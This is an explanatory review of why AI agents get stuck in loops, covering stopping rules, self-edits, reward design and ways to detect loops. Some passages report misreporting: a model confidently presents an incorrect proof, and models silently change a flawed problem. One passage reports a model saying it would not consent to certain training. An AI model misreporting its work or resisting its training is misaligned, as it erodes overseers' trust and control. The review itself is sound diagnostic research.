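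The objection about training text does not apply to the snakes or to Prasad's agents, which were not trained on text. But clinical terms can still suggest the wrong cause for their behaviour. Prasad accepts that the imitations are "computational analogies, not clinical equivalences". Yet when time at the drug fell from 0.78 to 0.74 between the two highest doses of the three-dimensional task, Prasad interpreted this as saturation and compared it to severe addiction. With five agents at each dose, such a small drop could easily be due to chance.

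Defenders of the clinical approach reply that people and machines face the same difficulty of making good choices with limited information and computation. Schulz and Dayan (2020), in *Computational Psychiatry for Computers*, sort the resulting failures into three kinds: solving the wrong problem, finding the wrong solution, and being adapted to the wrong environment. The drug tile is an example of solving the wrong problem, and Howard's robot is an example of finding the wrong solution. Prasad's anxious agents are adapted to the wrong environment because they still avoid a penalty that no longer exists. These categories are more useful than the word "compulsive" because each points to a different repair. Schulz and Dayan leave emotions aside and warn that computational psychiatry is a young field. *Emergence of psychopathological computations in large language models* (2025) likewise argues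 that claims of psychopathology in AI need evidence about internal processing but need not assume subjective experience.

Clinical theories can also yield predictions. In Prasad's experiments, mania alone led to death rates of 0.70 to 0.82 at the higher doses, but adding impulsivity reduced them to zero. Reaching the lava took several steps, and a short-sighted agent did not complete the approach. Prasad predicts that impulsivity will likewise make manic risk-taking less deadly in people. Researchers can test this prediction, but it may well be wrong because many dangerous acts take only a moment.

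Schulz and Scheuber criticise most existing work, but they also propose an experiment on compulsion itself. In an earlier study by Gillan and colleagues, people with OCD kept responding for outcomes that had become worthless, and knew less than other participants about which response earned which outcome. This could mean that they plan poorly towards goals or that their habits are too strong. An experimenter would separate the two explanations in a machine by training identical copies of an agent for a short or a long time, then giving each copy an outcome devaluation test.

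| If the agent persists because of | Effect of longer training | Knowledge of what each response earns | Disabling the link from cue to response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak planning | Little difference | Poor | The agent still persists |
| Excess habit | Persistence appears only after long training | Intact | The agent stops |

A clear result would show that one of these faults is enough to produce the behaviour in that agent. It would not show that people with OCD have the same fault, but researchers would know which explanation to test in patients first. Schulz and Scheuber have not run the experiment. Its most informative part is disabling the link between cue and response, which requires an agent whose habits and planning are in separable parts of the network. Current models rarely have this separation.

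## Tasks and software that give an agent no way to stop

If the coding agent's harness accepts only install commands and requires another after every failure, even a perfectly trained agent would use up its budget on failed commands. The record would look like perseveration, although no agent could have done better.

Real software is seldom this restrictive, but milder versions of the same faults are common. The program may have no rule for stopping, the results of an action may give the agent no new information, or the task may not allow "this cannot be done" as an answer. In such cases, retraining the agent could be the wrong fix.

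### Loops with no upper limit

Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, looked for missing stopping rules in 6,549 agent projects on GitHub. Their analyser examines code without running it. It searches for paths that lead from a model's output back to another call to a model or tool, then checks whether anything, such as a maximum number of turns, is certain to end the cycle. It flagged 74 cases, and human reviewers confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects.

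One was in a virtual assistant published by the chipmaker NVIDIA, which works like this:

1. The program sends the conversation to the model.
2. If the model replies with text or asks to use a tool, the program returns the reply and leaves the loop.
3. If the reply is empty, the program adds a message asking for "a real output" and goes back to step 1.

The program retries whenever the model returns an empty reply, with no limit on the number of attempts. If each reply had an independent 5% chance of being empty, three empty replies in a row would occur only once in 8,000 times, and the developers might never notice the missing limit. But if something in the conversation reliably makes the model return nothing, the program will keep retrying, and the conversation will grow by one message each time. A limit of three attempts would end this loop and would rarely stop a run in which the empty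 replies were random.

Hou and colleagues found one root cause behind all 68 cases, the lack of a reliable limit covering the loop. This finding is partly true by definition, because the reviewers confirmed a case only if it lacked such a limit. The conditions that controlled the loops are more informative. In 26 cases, stopping depended on the model's own output, and in 28, retrying depended on a tool's result. Most agent frameworks, the toolkits developers build on, offer limits, but developers can omit them or apply them to the wrong loop. For example, a cap of ten turns on one agent does not help if an outer loop keeps restarting that agent.

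The 47 projects are only 0.7% of those scanned. The analyser covered only eight frameworks and missed seven cases that two other methods found. On the other hand, reading the code can show that a loop could run forever, but not whether one has. The study also excluded agents that make no progress but stop at a limit, so it would not have counted the coding agent's ten commands.

A limit keeps a loop short but doesn't give the agent anything better to do. *ProdPilot* (2026) describes a system that prepares AI-written software for release and allows three attempts per problem and five cycles per run. With the same limit, the coding agent would have sent three useless commands instead of ten, but nobody would have learned that the name was misspelt.

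### Repairing code that already works

Repetition can help when each attempt brings new information. *ATLAS* (2026) describes a system that translates compiled programs back into code that is easier to analyse, and corrects each draft using feedback on its errors. The share of translations that could be run successfully rose from 56.9% for the first draft to 94.5% after five rounds. Two more rounds raised it only to 95.0%.

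Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, studied what happens without such feedback. They took 40 submissions to each of 20 programming problems, some correct and some not, and asked a model to fix any bugs. They then repeatedly gave the resulting program back to the model with the same request. The model never saw test results or a record of its earlier edits.

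With greedy decoding, each program depends only on the one before it:

Cₙ₊₁ = f(Cₙ)

Here Cₙ is the program after n rounds and f is the model with its fixed prompt. If a program recurs, the same sequence of programs will follow it again. Only finitely many programs exist up to any given length, so a long enough run of any model in this set-up, however well trained, must either settle on one program or cycle through several forever.

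Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite alternated between two edits. It removed a "+ 1" from a formula in one round and put it back in the next, explaining each time that it was correcting a miscalculated length. Each explanation argued for the opposite of the edit it came with. The model could not detect that it was undoing its own work, so it was not ignoring feedback.

The table shows the average chance per round of breaking a correct program or repairing a broken one, in greedy runs that began with correct programs.

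| Model | Type of edit | Breaks a correct program | Repairs a broken program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | One small edit | 29.3% | 6.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Whole program | 16.5% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | One small edit | 42.4% | 4.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Whole program | 9.9% | 1.6% |

If the rates in the first row stayed constant, the share of correct programs would settle at 0.062 / (0.062 + 0.293), or about 17%, even if every program started out correct. The rates varied with the starting point, so this is only a rough estimate.

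The harness clearly caused some of the cycling. Gemini fell into cycles much more often when it had to make one small edit at a time than when it could rewrite the whole program. Wang-Lin and colleagues suggest that a full rewrite lets the model keep the program's logic consistent, whereas a small edit may need another edit to compensate for it.

The models did have a way to stop, because the prompt for small edits told them to answer "None" if they found no bugs, but they often proposed a repair anyway. In Qwen, the researchers found a direction in the model's internal activity that separated programs it confidently judged buggy from those it judged sound. Subtracting this direction stopped all edits, so the correct programs stayed intact but none of the broken ones were repaired. Adding it led the model to find a fault in a correct "Hello, World!" program. The model's readiness to see bugs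 therefore contributed to the loop, but reducing it did not make the model better at telling good code from bad.

Both models are small, and stronger ones may be better at leaving code alone, but they still sometimes change too much. According to *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026), GPT-5.5 repaired 82% of programs in one test, but its unnecessary changes were more than four times as large as those of Claude Opus 4.7. The request may also mislead a model, since asking it to fix a bug implies that there is one. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites an experiment by Mao and colleagues in which agents were told that work already verified as correct was faulty, and then damaged it.

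### When accurate observations do not help

Accurate feedback can still give an agent little useful information. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (Zenkri and Brock, 2026) tested models on a mechanical puzzle with four movable parts, some of which block others. The model has 20 steps to work out the right order and move a target part. When it tries to move a blocked part, nothing moves, so it gets the same description of the puzzle again.

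In a simulated version with perfect descriptions, GPT-4o solved the puzzle in 23% of trials and repeated some sequence of three or more actions in about 80%. The researchers then misreported the results of its actions at random. When 40% of the reports were false, the model succeeded 2.85 times as often, and the share of trials with repeated sequences was about 26% lower.

The model did best when close to half its reports were false, even though reports that are false half the time carry no information. The false reports probably acted like a higher sampling temperature, making the model's actions more varied by changing what it read. Zenkri and Brock suggest that when a description stays the same, the model gets no new signal to prompt a different action.

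The higher success rate may also partly explain the drop in loops. If a trial ended when the model solved the puzzle, successful trials had fewer steps in which a sequence could recur. Each noise level had only 30 trials, and GPT-4o is an old model.

The accurate descriptions contained enough information. On the physical puzzle, a simple strategy modelled on how people approach such problems succeeded every time when given exact descriptions. When an action moves nothing, a good problem solver can rule it out until something else changes. GPT-4o's environment made it easy to get stuck repeating actions, but a better agent would have stopped repeating them.

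### A broken tool and an unprovable inequality

The system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes two much longer struggles. In one, Anthropic asked the model a simple question that it needed a command-line tool to answer, but the tool returned no output. The model could not tell whether its commands were failing or only their output was getting lost. It made 847 attempts, trying more and more unusual methods, and wrote comments in its code such as "This is getting desperate". Finally it drafted and redrafted an apology for being unable to answer.

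Anthropic tracked the model's internal representations of emotions, as it had for answer thrashing. The "frustrated" reading peaked early, as the first dozen commands failed. The "desperate" reading built up gradually and then fluctuated, and the "sorry" reading rose during the apology.

The other task was to prove an algebraic inequality that could not be proved as stated. The model soon noticed that the problem left something unspecified, but it tried to find a real proof anyway. Its "desperate" reading rose and stayed high while the model wrote that it was giving up but kept going. The reading fell when the model settled for a trivial case in which the free variables were zero. The model then went over this approach 56 times, and the reading jumped again when it briefly doubted the approach. Near the end, the "hopeful" and "satisfied" readings rose as the model confidently presented an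 incorrect proof.

The "desperate" reading fell when the model found an easier goal and rose when that goal seemed doubtful, so it did not simply count failures. It may partly reflect the words the model was writing, especially when they included "desperate". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports evidence that such representations influence behaviour, but says they also respond to surface wording. These two transcripts alone cannot show that desperation kept the model going.

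Only parts of these episodes were strictly loops. During the 847 attempts the model kept changing its method, so the clearer failure was that it didn't stop sooner. It was free to stop and say that the tool was broken, and it eventually did. In the inequality task, the instruction to write a proof may have discouraged the correct answer, that no proof existed. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), a study of 14 models, describes similar replies that noted a flaw in a problem and still returned numbers. Some of them solved a corrected version without saying so, much as Mythos Preview fell back on the trivial case.

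Faulty tasks can be found and fixed. Anthropic sometimes located badly posed training tasks by looking for signs of negative emotion in the model.

### Conversations that neither side can end

Some tasks have no goal and so no natural end. Anthropic connected pairs of identical models for 30 turns, told them they could act freely, and recorded 200 conversations for each model. Some pairs began by inventing a small project, but they usually dropped it within a few turns.

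| Model | Notable way of ending | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Strings of celebratory phrases and cosmic symbols | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 57% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Circular talk about being unable to conclude | 55% |

In one conversation, two copies of Mythos Preview wrote a sonnet together and then tried to say goodbye. One promised to let the next symbol be the last word. The other thanked it for the promise and said it would let that be the last word, but the first replied with a turtle emoji. The models could not stop because the software required another turn after every farewell, and an emoji was about as close as they could get to not replying.

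The conversations continued after the models had finished because the set-up ran for 30 turns. Since this was the same for every model, the differences in how they ended up repeating themselves must come from the models, presumably from their training.

A model that has no way to stop can sometimes improvise one. When a user sent Claude Sonnet 3.5 only the word "hi" over and over, the model warned that it would stop responding and then answered with "[No response]". In the same situation, Mythos Preview typically invented long serial stories with recurring characters and climaxes at round numbers. Its replies eventually shrank to an emoji or a "hi".

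### Should a capable agent stop anyway?

These improvised exits support the main objection to blaming the task or software. A competent agent should notice without being told that its efforts are futile, and almost any agent that can write text can report a problem. Even a harness that accepts only commands will often let the agent leave a note in a file. If this objection is right, inescapable loops are rare, and an agent that keeps going when nobody has mentioned an exit also shows a weakness in its training.

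A simple calculation shows how quickly futility should become apparent. Suppose an agent starts out thinking it equally likely that a tool is permanently broken or that each attempt has a 30% chance of working. After n failures, the probability that the tool can work is

0.7ⁿ / (1 + 0.7ⁿ)

After 12 failures this is about 1.4%, so the next attempt has a 0.4% chance of success. A genuinely new method should be given a higher chance than that, which partly justifies Mythos Preview's early workarounds, but it is hard to justify several hundred of them the same way.

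*AgentAbstain* (2026) tested agents on two versions of each task, one in which they should act and one in which they should not. No agent scored above 60% on the benchmark's paired score. On average, agents were right 80.6% of the time when they should act and 59.1% when they should not. Lack of skill does not explain the gap, because the median agent failed to hold back 41% of the time even on pairs where it could do the version that called for action.

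Gemini 3 Flash was right on 91.7% of the tasks that called for action but only 43.6% of those that called for restraint. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only exception to this pattern, scoring 76.5% on action and 79.0% on restraint. Restraint therefore seems to be a separate ability that training can strengthen or leave undeveloped. Declining to act differs somewhat from giving up after repeated failure, but both depend on recognising that acting will not help.

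In an excerpt from a training transcript that Anthropic published, Claude Opus 4.8 kept reconsidering which network names a piece of code should accept, although nothing external prevented it from stopping. It announced its choice as final, changed its mind, promised to stop second-guessing, and changed its mind again, ending with the choice it had made at the start of the excerpt.

Despite this objection, the agent's surroundings can still be partly responsible, because a loop can require both a fault in the software and a weakness in the agent. NVIDIA's assistant would run forever only if the model kept returning nothing, and such a model would do far less damage in a program that stopped after three attempts.

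### Giving a model a way out

Giving agents a way to quit tests whether the lack of one is the whole problem. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) did this with 12 models on 144 simulated tasks in which the user's instructions were ambiguous and a mistake could do harm. One prompt allowed the agent to quit at any time. Another required it to quit in certain situations, such as when it could not rule out bad consequences or needed more information. The table shows how often five of the models quit.

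| Model | Told it may quit | Told when it must quit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 34% | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 58% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 3% | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 1% | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1% | 0% |

On average across all 12 models, agents quit about 10% of tasks with permission alone and 25% with the rules. Another language model scored safety from 0 to 3, and the score rose by 0.17 points with permission alone and 0.40 with the rules. The rules lowered the average helpfulness score by only 0.03, which suggests that the agents mostly quit tasks they would have handled badly.

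A model that rarely quits can still be safe. GPT-5 rarely quit, but it scored 1.78 for safety even without either instruction, while no other model scored above 1.01. Llama 3.1 8B also rarely quit, and it scored only 0.45.

The agents in Bonagiri and colleagues' experiment could already end a task by saying in a final answer that they could not proceed, so the prompts mostly pointed out an existing exit. In several models, a few sentences of instruction were enough to change the agents' reluctance to quit. Bonagiri and colleagues call this reluctance a "compulsion to act", but it looks more like a default assumption about what the user wants than an inability to act on a judgement. The experiment also tested risky instructions rather than repeated failures, so it does not show how many loops an exit would prevent.

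Anthropic has given some models a way to end conversations, but mainly for a different reason. It considers the feature an easy precaution in case models have welfare. Anthropic announced in *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) that the two models could end chats in extreme cases of persistent abuse or harmful requests. According to *AI Can Hang Up Now It Still Takes the Abuse*, the feature has since reached Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

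Letting models leave abusive chats would not help in most of the situations in which they show distress. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.8 expressed negative emotion in 2.6% of a sample of chats. Task failure caused 92.3% of these cases, while users who became insulting after the model made mistakes accounted for 4.1%.

Models' statements about exits are mixed. Eleos AI Research, which studies AI welfare, interviewed Mythos Preview and found that it reliably asked for the ability to leave some interactions. Opus 4.8 ranked the ability to end conversations among the changes it wanted least, though it chose this ability more often for another copy of itself than for its own conversation. Training shapes such answers, so they are weak evidence of what a model needs. In at least two of three longer interviews, Opus 4.8 also said it would not consent to reinforcement learning on tasks that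 its developers knew to be broken. Developers could address this by repairing or removing those tasks.

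## Does a loop show that the reward was wrong?

Someone who sees a trained agent going in circles may conclude that its training rewarded it for doing so. Step by step, the argument is:

1. Training makes an agent do more of whatever earns reward.
2. This agent keeps repeating something useless.
3. Its training must therefore have rewarded the repetition.
4. Its designers did not want the repetition, so they misspecified the reward.

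The third step does not always follow from the first two, because things other than reward can make a behaviour common. Student models trained only to imitate a teacher's text receive no reward, yet some loop far more often than the teacher.

A loop may still be evidence of a faulty reward, but the strength of that evidence depends on how often agents loop for other reasons. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an agent's training rewarded repetition, and that agents trained this way loop on 80% of hard tasks. If other agents loop on only 5% of hard tasks, seeing a loop on one raises the probability that training rewarded repetition from 20% to 80%. If other agents loop on 40%, the probability rises only to 33%. Small distilled models under greedy decoding are closer to the second case.

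### Circles that give an agent time to plan

The second premise can also be wrong, because repetition that looks useless may help. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes across a grid onto target squares but cannot pull them, so one bad push can make a level impossible. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) studied a network that had learned the game by reinforcement learning. The network sometimes walked in a circle, usually near the start of a level, and returned to the same square without touching a box. Each step lowered its score by 0.1 points, so the circles looked wasteful.

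The network could carry a plan from one step to the next and improve it. To read the plan, Taufeeque and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict from the network's internal activity where each box would later go. On hard levels, the plan's accuracy score was 51% when a circle began, compared with 68% at the same point in episodes where the agent was not circling. The score rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during circles and by 0.60 elsewhere.

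The agent therefore seemed to circle when its plan was poor, and three interventions support this. When the researchers made the agent wait six steps before its first move, about 75% of the early circles disappeared. When they replaced a circle that was about to begin with the same number of waiting steps, the agent followed its original route for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. They also trained new agents that could choose to do nothing, with a smaller penalty than for moving. The smaller this penalty was, the more often the agents did nothing instead of circling, while the total time they spent waiting or circling stayed roughly constant.

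Finishing a level earned 10 points and circling for four steps lost 0.4, so circling increased the expected reward if it raised the chance of finishing by more than 4 percentage points. The threshold was actually lower, because an agent that failed kept losing points until time ran out. Six waiting steps raised the success rate by 4.7%, and they helped more on harder levels. Training had therefore rewarded the circling because it helped the agent solve levels, but the reward was not misspecified. The third step of the argument is true here, but the fourth is false.

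A follow-up paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), helps explain why the extra time is useful. It found that the network builds paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, a little at a time. When a path runs into an obstacle, the network erases it from that end, which lets another path take over. Wiping the stored contents of the parts that hold these paths cut the success rate by 57.6%, while wiping the other parts cut it by 10.5%. The team found similar parts in four more networks they had trained separately.

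The same agent also circles after it has made a level impossible, and continues until time runs out. It loses 0.1 points per step whatever it does and has no way to give up, so no other behavior would score higher. The two kinds of circling would look alike in a record of the agent's positions. A penalty for revisiting squares might suppress both, but it would also take away planning time that the agent needs. A better test of whether a loop is useful is to give the agent the benefit the loop might provide, here time to compute, and see whether the loop disappears.

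### Longer answers that no reward favoured

The first premise is sound, but a behaviour can grow during reinforcement learning without having earned more reward. The clearest evidence concerns the length of answers.

Many reasoning models learn by a method called GRPO. The model writes a group of answers to each problem, and the training program computes an advantage for each one:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

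Training then makes the tokens of an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The usual formula also divides each answer's contribution by its length. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that this favours long wrong answers over short ones.

Suppose one answer in a group of four is correct and scores 1, while the other three score 0. Each wrong answer then has an advantage of about −0.58. Dividing by length gives −0.00058 per token for a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens and −0.000058 per token for one of 10,000. The reward is the same for both, but training discourages each token of the longer answer only a tenth as strongly. Liu and colleagues removed the divisions by length and by standard deviation without changing the reward, and found that wrong answers no longer kept growing.

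In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues trained distilled Qwen-1.5B on four problems that it never solved, so every answer scored −0.5. They used PPO, an older method whose loss is also averaged over the tokens of an answer. The model's answers still grew longer, and the training loss fell as they grew. Fatemi and colleagues dispute some details of Liu and colleagues' explanation but agree that negative advantages encourage longer answers. They call the growth fundamentally different from exploiting a badly designed reward. Four problems are a narrow basis for that conclusion, but a constant reward cannot favour long answers over short ones.

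Other comparisons support this. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that a model trained on both correct and incorrect answers wrote longer answers than one trained only on correct answers. According to *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), a related method called GSPO tends instead to make answers shorter and shorter. Whether answers get longer or shorter can therefore depend on the formula that turns rewards into updates.

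These four studies measured length, not repetition, so they do not show that the extra text was a loop. But Fatemi and colleagues note that models often repeat themselves endlessly after reaching a dead end. If a loop did arise this way, the learning rule would be at fault, not the reward. The learning rule is also at fault in Redish's account of addiction, but that is the only similarity, since nothing in GRPO makes the model overvalue the long answer.

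Random rewards do not favour any behaviour, but they can still change a model in a consistent direction. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes experiments in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a standard mathematics test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about why Qwen improved. One explanation is that a limit on the size of each update amplified a style of reasoning the model already tended to use. Another is that the model had already been trained on the test problems, since it could often complete them from the first 60% of their text.

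### Should a missing penalty count as a mistake?

Suppose a model earns 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. It cannot solve a problem, and it repeats a paragraph until it reaches the length limit. Admitting after 500 tokens that it was stuck would also have earned 0, so the reward neither favoured nor discouraged the loop.

A misspecified reward, in the sense used so far, scores an unwanted behaviour above the one the designers wanted, so a tie does not qualify. A critic could reply that the designers surely prefer a short failure to a long one, and that a reward which ignores this preference is wrong. This is a reasonable use of "wrong", and it points to a change the designers can make, since even a small penalty for length would break the tie.

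Every reward leaves out something its designers care about, so under the wider definition, almost any unwanted behaviour in an agent trained by reinforcement learning would show that the reward was wrong. No experiment could count against that conclusion, and developers could no longer use it to decide what to repair. If a loop earns the same reward as the alternative, the model has no reason to prefer the loop, so something else must have produced it, such as imperfect learning or the length bias in GRPO.

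A penalty for length is also hard to set. At 0.0001 points per token, an extra 9,500 tokens reduce the reward by 0.95 points, so a longer attempt is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 95 percentage points. At a tenth of that rate, it has to raise the chance by more than 9.5 percentage points. The higher penalty would discourage looping, but also most long reasoning. It is more useful to ask whether the reward favoured the loop, discouraged it or did neither, and to call the reward "misspecified" only if it favoured the loop.

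### What each explanation predicts

The four explanations make different predictions about what happens when someone examines the training scores or changes the agent's situation.

| Test | The reward favours the loop | Imperfect learning | Faulty learning rule, as in Redish's model | No way to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the loop score higher in training than the alternatives? | Yes | No | Not necessarily, but the agent values it above what it earns | No, nothing available scores better or worse |
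| Does it stop when developers correct the reward and continue training? | Usually, if the agent tries the alternatives | Not because of the correction, though more training may help | Only if whatever triggers the fault also goes | No |
| Does it depend on temperature or on repeated text? | Only weakly if the preference is strong | Often strongly | Only weakly if the preference is strong | The attempts may vary, but they continue |
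| Does it end when the agent gets a way out? | Often not, unless training also rewarded leaving | Sometimes, if the agent has learned to leave | Less and less often as training goes on | Yes |

The first two tests require access to the agent's training, which outsiders rarely have. The scores are informative only if the developers compare the loop with other things the agent could have done on the same task, as OpenAI did when it compared answers with and without goblins. The developers also have to count the loop's indirect benefits. In Sokoban, an agent loses points while it circles, but the circling helps it regain them later.

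Developers can draw the wrong conclusion from whether a loop stops after they correct the reward. The original reward may still have caused a loop that continues after the correction, since Prasad's anxious agents mostly kept avoiding a route after its penalty was gone. If the loop stops, it may have stopped only because the agent received more training. Developers can check this by giving an identical copy the same amount of further training under the old reward.

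Changing the temperature or the context is easier, but the results are more ambiguous. A higher temperature would also break a loop that the reward caused if the reward had made the loop only slightly more likely than the alternative. Copying from the context can prolong a loop whatever started it. Schulz and Scheuber suggest starting a new conversation, which removes the old context and leaves what the agent learned in training. The experimenter also has to delete any notes the agent wrote to itself, because the agent would read them at the start.

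It helps to check that an agent can use a way out of a loop before offering it one. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) recommends testing capabilities first, because an agent that consistently fails at a goal may be pursuing it without the necessary skill. Similarly, an agent that ignores a new command for reporting failure may not know how to use it.

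A fault like the one in Redish's model would be hard to find in a model trained with GRPO. GRPO keeps no running estimate of value that could grow too large, and subtracting the group average would cancel any fixed amount the training program added to every answer's reward. PPO does learn a value estimate, so developers who use it could check whether the estimate for a loop kept rising above the reward the loop earned.

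### Making the outcome worthless

Outcome devaluation, the test that separates habits from actions aimed at a result, could also help diagnose loops. *Predictive representations* (2024) traces such experiments to Adams and Dickinson in 1981. *Navigation through the complex world* (2023) describes the classic method, in which experimenters pair the food with an injection of lithium chloride. After this pairing, extensively trained animals often keep performing the action that used to produce the food.

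Good versions of the test rule out simpler explanations. *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure* tested rats that could earn grain pellets from one lever and chocolate pellets from another. Before the test, each rat had an hour to eat as much as it wanted of one of the two foods. A rat that was merely less hungry should press both levers less, while a rat working for a particular food should mainly press less on the lever for the food it had just eaten. Neither lever delivered food for the first five minutes, because a rat acting from habit could otherwise have learned during the test that it no longer wanted that food.

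How often a rat presses a lever does not show which kind of control produces the pressing. *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus* compares two groups of five rats, one trained with sugar solution and the other with grain pellets. The groups pressed about equally often during training, but devaluation affected them differently. Similarly, the number of times an agent repeats a command does not show what the agent is trying to achieve.

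Adapting the test to a language model takes care. The food that trained a rat to press is also what the rat can work for during the test. A deployed model receives no reward while it runs, so it can work only for results described in its context, such as an installed package. Schulz and Scheuber suggest devaluing an outcome either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent that it is now worthless. If the parameters stay fixed, only the second method works.

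For the coding agent that kept resending an install command, the test could go like this:

1. Let the agent send the failing command twice.
2. Tell it that the project no longer needs the package. In a comparison run, tell it that the project no longer needs some other package.
3. Answer every further command with the same neutral acknowledgement, so that the replies teach it nothing.
4. Count how often it sends the install command again in each version.
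5. Ask a copy of the agent what the command was for and whether the project still needs the package.

If the agent stops only when the package itself becomes unnecessary, it was sending the command in order to get the package. If it continues in both versions but its copy answers correctly, the agent had the information but did not act on it. If the copy answers wrongly, the agent may have missed the message. Repeating the test with a summary in place of the history would help distinguish a habit in the parameters from copying from the context.

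The result would not show what training had rewarded. A model rewarded for persistence might still stop when told that the package is unnecessary, and a model that continues out of habit could have learned the habit from either reward or imitation. Stopping would not prove that the agent plans, either. *Predictive representations* points out that an agent can pass many devaluation tests just by remembering which outcomes tend to follow its actions and looking up their current value.

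Long training may also not produce habits reliably. Schulz and Scheuber cite five attempts by de Wit and colleagues to create habits in healthy people through overtraining, all of which failed. So a machine that stayed sensitive to devaluation after long training might behave much as a person would.

Nobody seems to have run a full devaluation test on a language-model agent yet. Only three of the 43 studies that Schulz and Scheuber reviewed compared rival psychiatric theories, and those concerned psychosis, depression and helplessness rather than compulsion.

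### Habits that outlive their reward

ChatGPT's goblin habit is a hard case for the second test in the table, because a later model could learn the habit from training examples and keep it after the reward was removed.

The reward was still misspecified when OpenAI used it, because it scored answers with goblins above equally suitable answers without them. That remains true even if later models learned the habit by imitation. But the reward may no longer sustain the habit. If the examples are enough to sustain it, correcting the reward again would not help, and developers would have to remove the examples instead. Whether the reward was wrong can therefore depend on whether the question is about how the habit began or why it continues.

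A few looping examples in the training data may be enough to make a loop hard to leave. Pipis and colleagues tested this on their map task by making 0.1% of the training walks go back and forth forever between the start and the junction. The trained model behaved almost normally at the beginning of a walk, but once it began to loop, its probability of going back rose towards 1. When the model was trained without those examples, that probability stayed roughly constant. Someone who tested only the finished model would find that the loop depended on repeated text, and might never suspect the training data.

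To separate the two causes, developers could train four copies of a model, one for each combination of keeping or removing the suspect reward and the suspect examples. If the habit vanished only when both were removed, either one alone could sustain it. Four full training runs would be very expensive for a large model, but a smaller model or a single stage of training might be enough.

### An illustrative diagnosis

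The following example diagnosis of the coding agent uses invented figures. The developers run the agent 100 times on the task with the misspelt package name, allowing ten commands per run. In 70 runs, the agent resends the command after the first failure, and in 60 of those it keeps resending it until it has used all ten commands.

They first show the agent the error message in a new conversation and ask what is wrong. It suggests that a name is misspelt 93 times out of 100, so it has the knowledge it needs. They then make one change at a time, with 100 runs for each.

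| Change | Runs with a resend after the first failure | Runs that use the whole budget on the command |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 60 |
| Add a command for reporting failure | 68 | 54 |
| Replace the history with a summary after the second failure | 70 | 21 |
| Say after the second failure that the project no longer needs the package | 70 | 9 |

The way out makes little difference, and the drop from 60 to 54 could easily be chance. The summary prevents most of the long loops, which suggests that the agent is copying its earlier commands. But copying cannot explain the first resend, because the context then contains only one attempt. The agent nearly always stops when the package becomes unnecessary, while a message about a different package leaves the figure at 58, so the agent is not simply acting from habit.

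The developers therefore look at the training scores. A successful installation earned 1 point, and a judge added 0.2 for trying again after a failure. In training episodes with similar errors, agents that searched for the right name succeeded three times in four and averaged 0.95 points. Agents that repeated the same command until the end got 0.2, and agents that reported the error and stopped got 0. Searching earned more than looping, as the designers wanted, but looping also earned more than an honest report.

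Two copies of the agent received further training to test whether this mattered, one with the 0.2-point bonus and one without it. The copy trained with the bonus still resends the command in 69 runs and uses the whole budget in 59, compared with 25 and 21 for the copy trained without it.

The bonus therefore caused most of the first resends. It does not explain how long the loops lasted, since about 85% of the runs with a resend used up the budget both before the change and after it. The developers remove the bonus, give some credit for an accurate report of failure, and have the harness summarise the history after repeated errors. If they had stopped at the summary test, they would have blamed copying alone and left the bonus in place.

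## How evaluations detect loops and failure to disengage

Most developers have far more transcripts than anyone can read, so they use automatic measures to find loops. The simplest detect repeated text, and the most elaborate use a second model to check whether an agent is still trying the same thing. Every measure misses some loops and flags some useful behaviour, so loop rates are comparable only if they come from the same measure.

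### Repeated text

Long exact repeats, such as the 30-token strings that Pipis and colleagues counted, are the easiest loops to find. A compression program can also detect repetition without a fixed string length, because it shortens text by replacing repeated passages with references to earlier copies.

Van Strien found in *Three cheap checks for OCR output stuck in a loop* (2026) that this works well on models that turn scanned pages into text. In a comparison from November 2026, 19 of 26 such models got stuck on at least one of 2,165 pages, and the worst got stuck on more than 6% of them. Given a blank page from an 1881 entomology journal, one model wrote "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" about 1,490 times before it reached its output limit. The count of 19 models partly reflects the number of pages, because a model that loops on only one page in a thousand has an 89% chance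 of getting stuck at least once in 2,165 pages.

The rule applies to outputs of at least 3,000 characters. It compresses the last 500 characters and flags the output if they shrink to less than 30% of their original size. The end of the fox page shrank to 11.6%. Compressing the whole output would catch fewer loops, because a model may transcribe most of a page correctly before it starts repeating itself.

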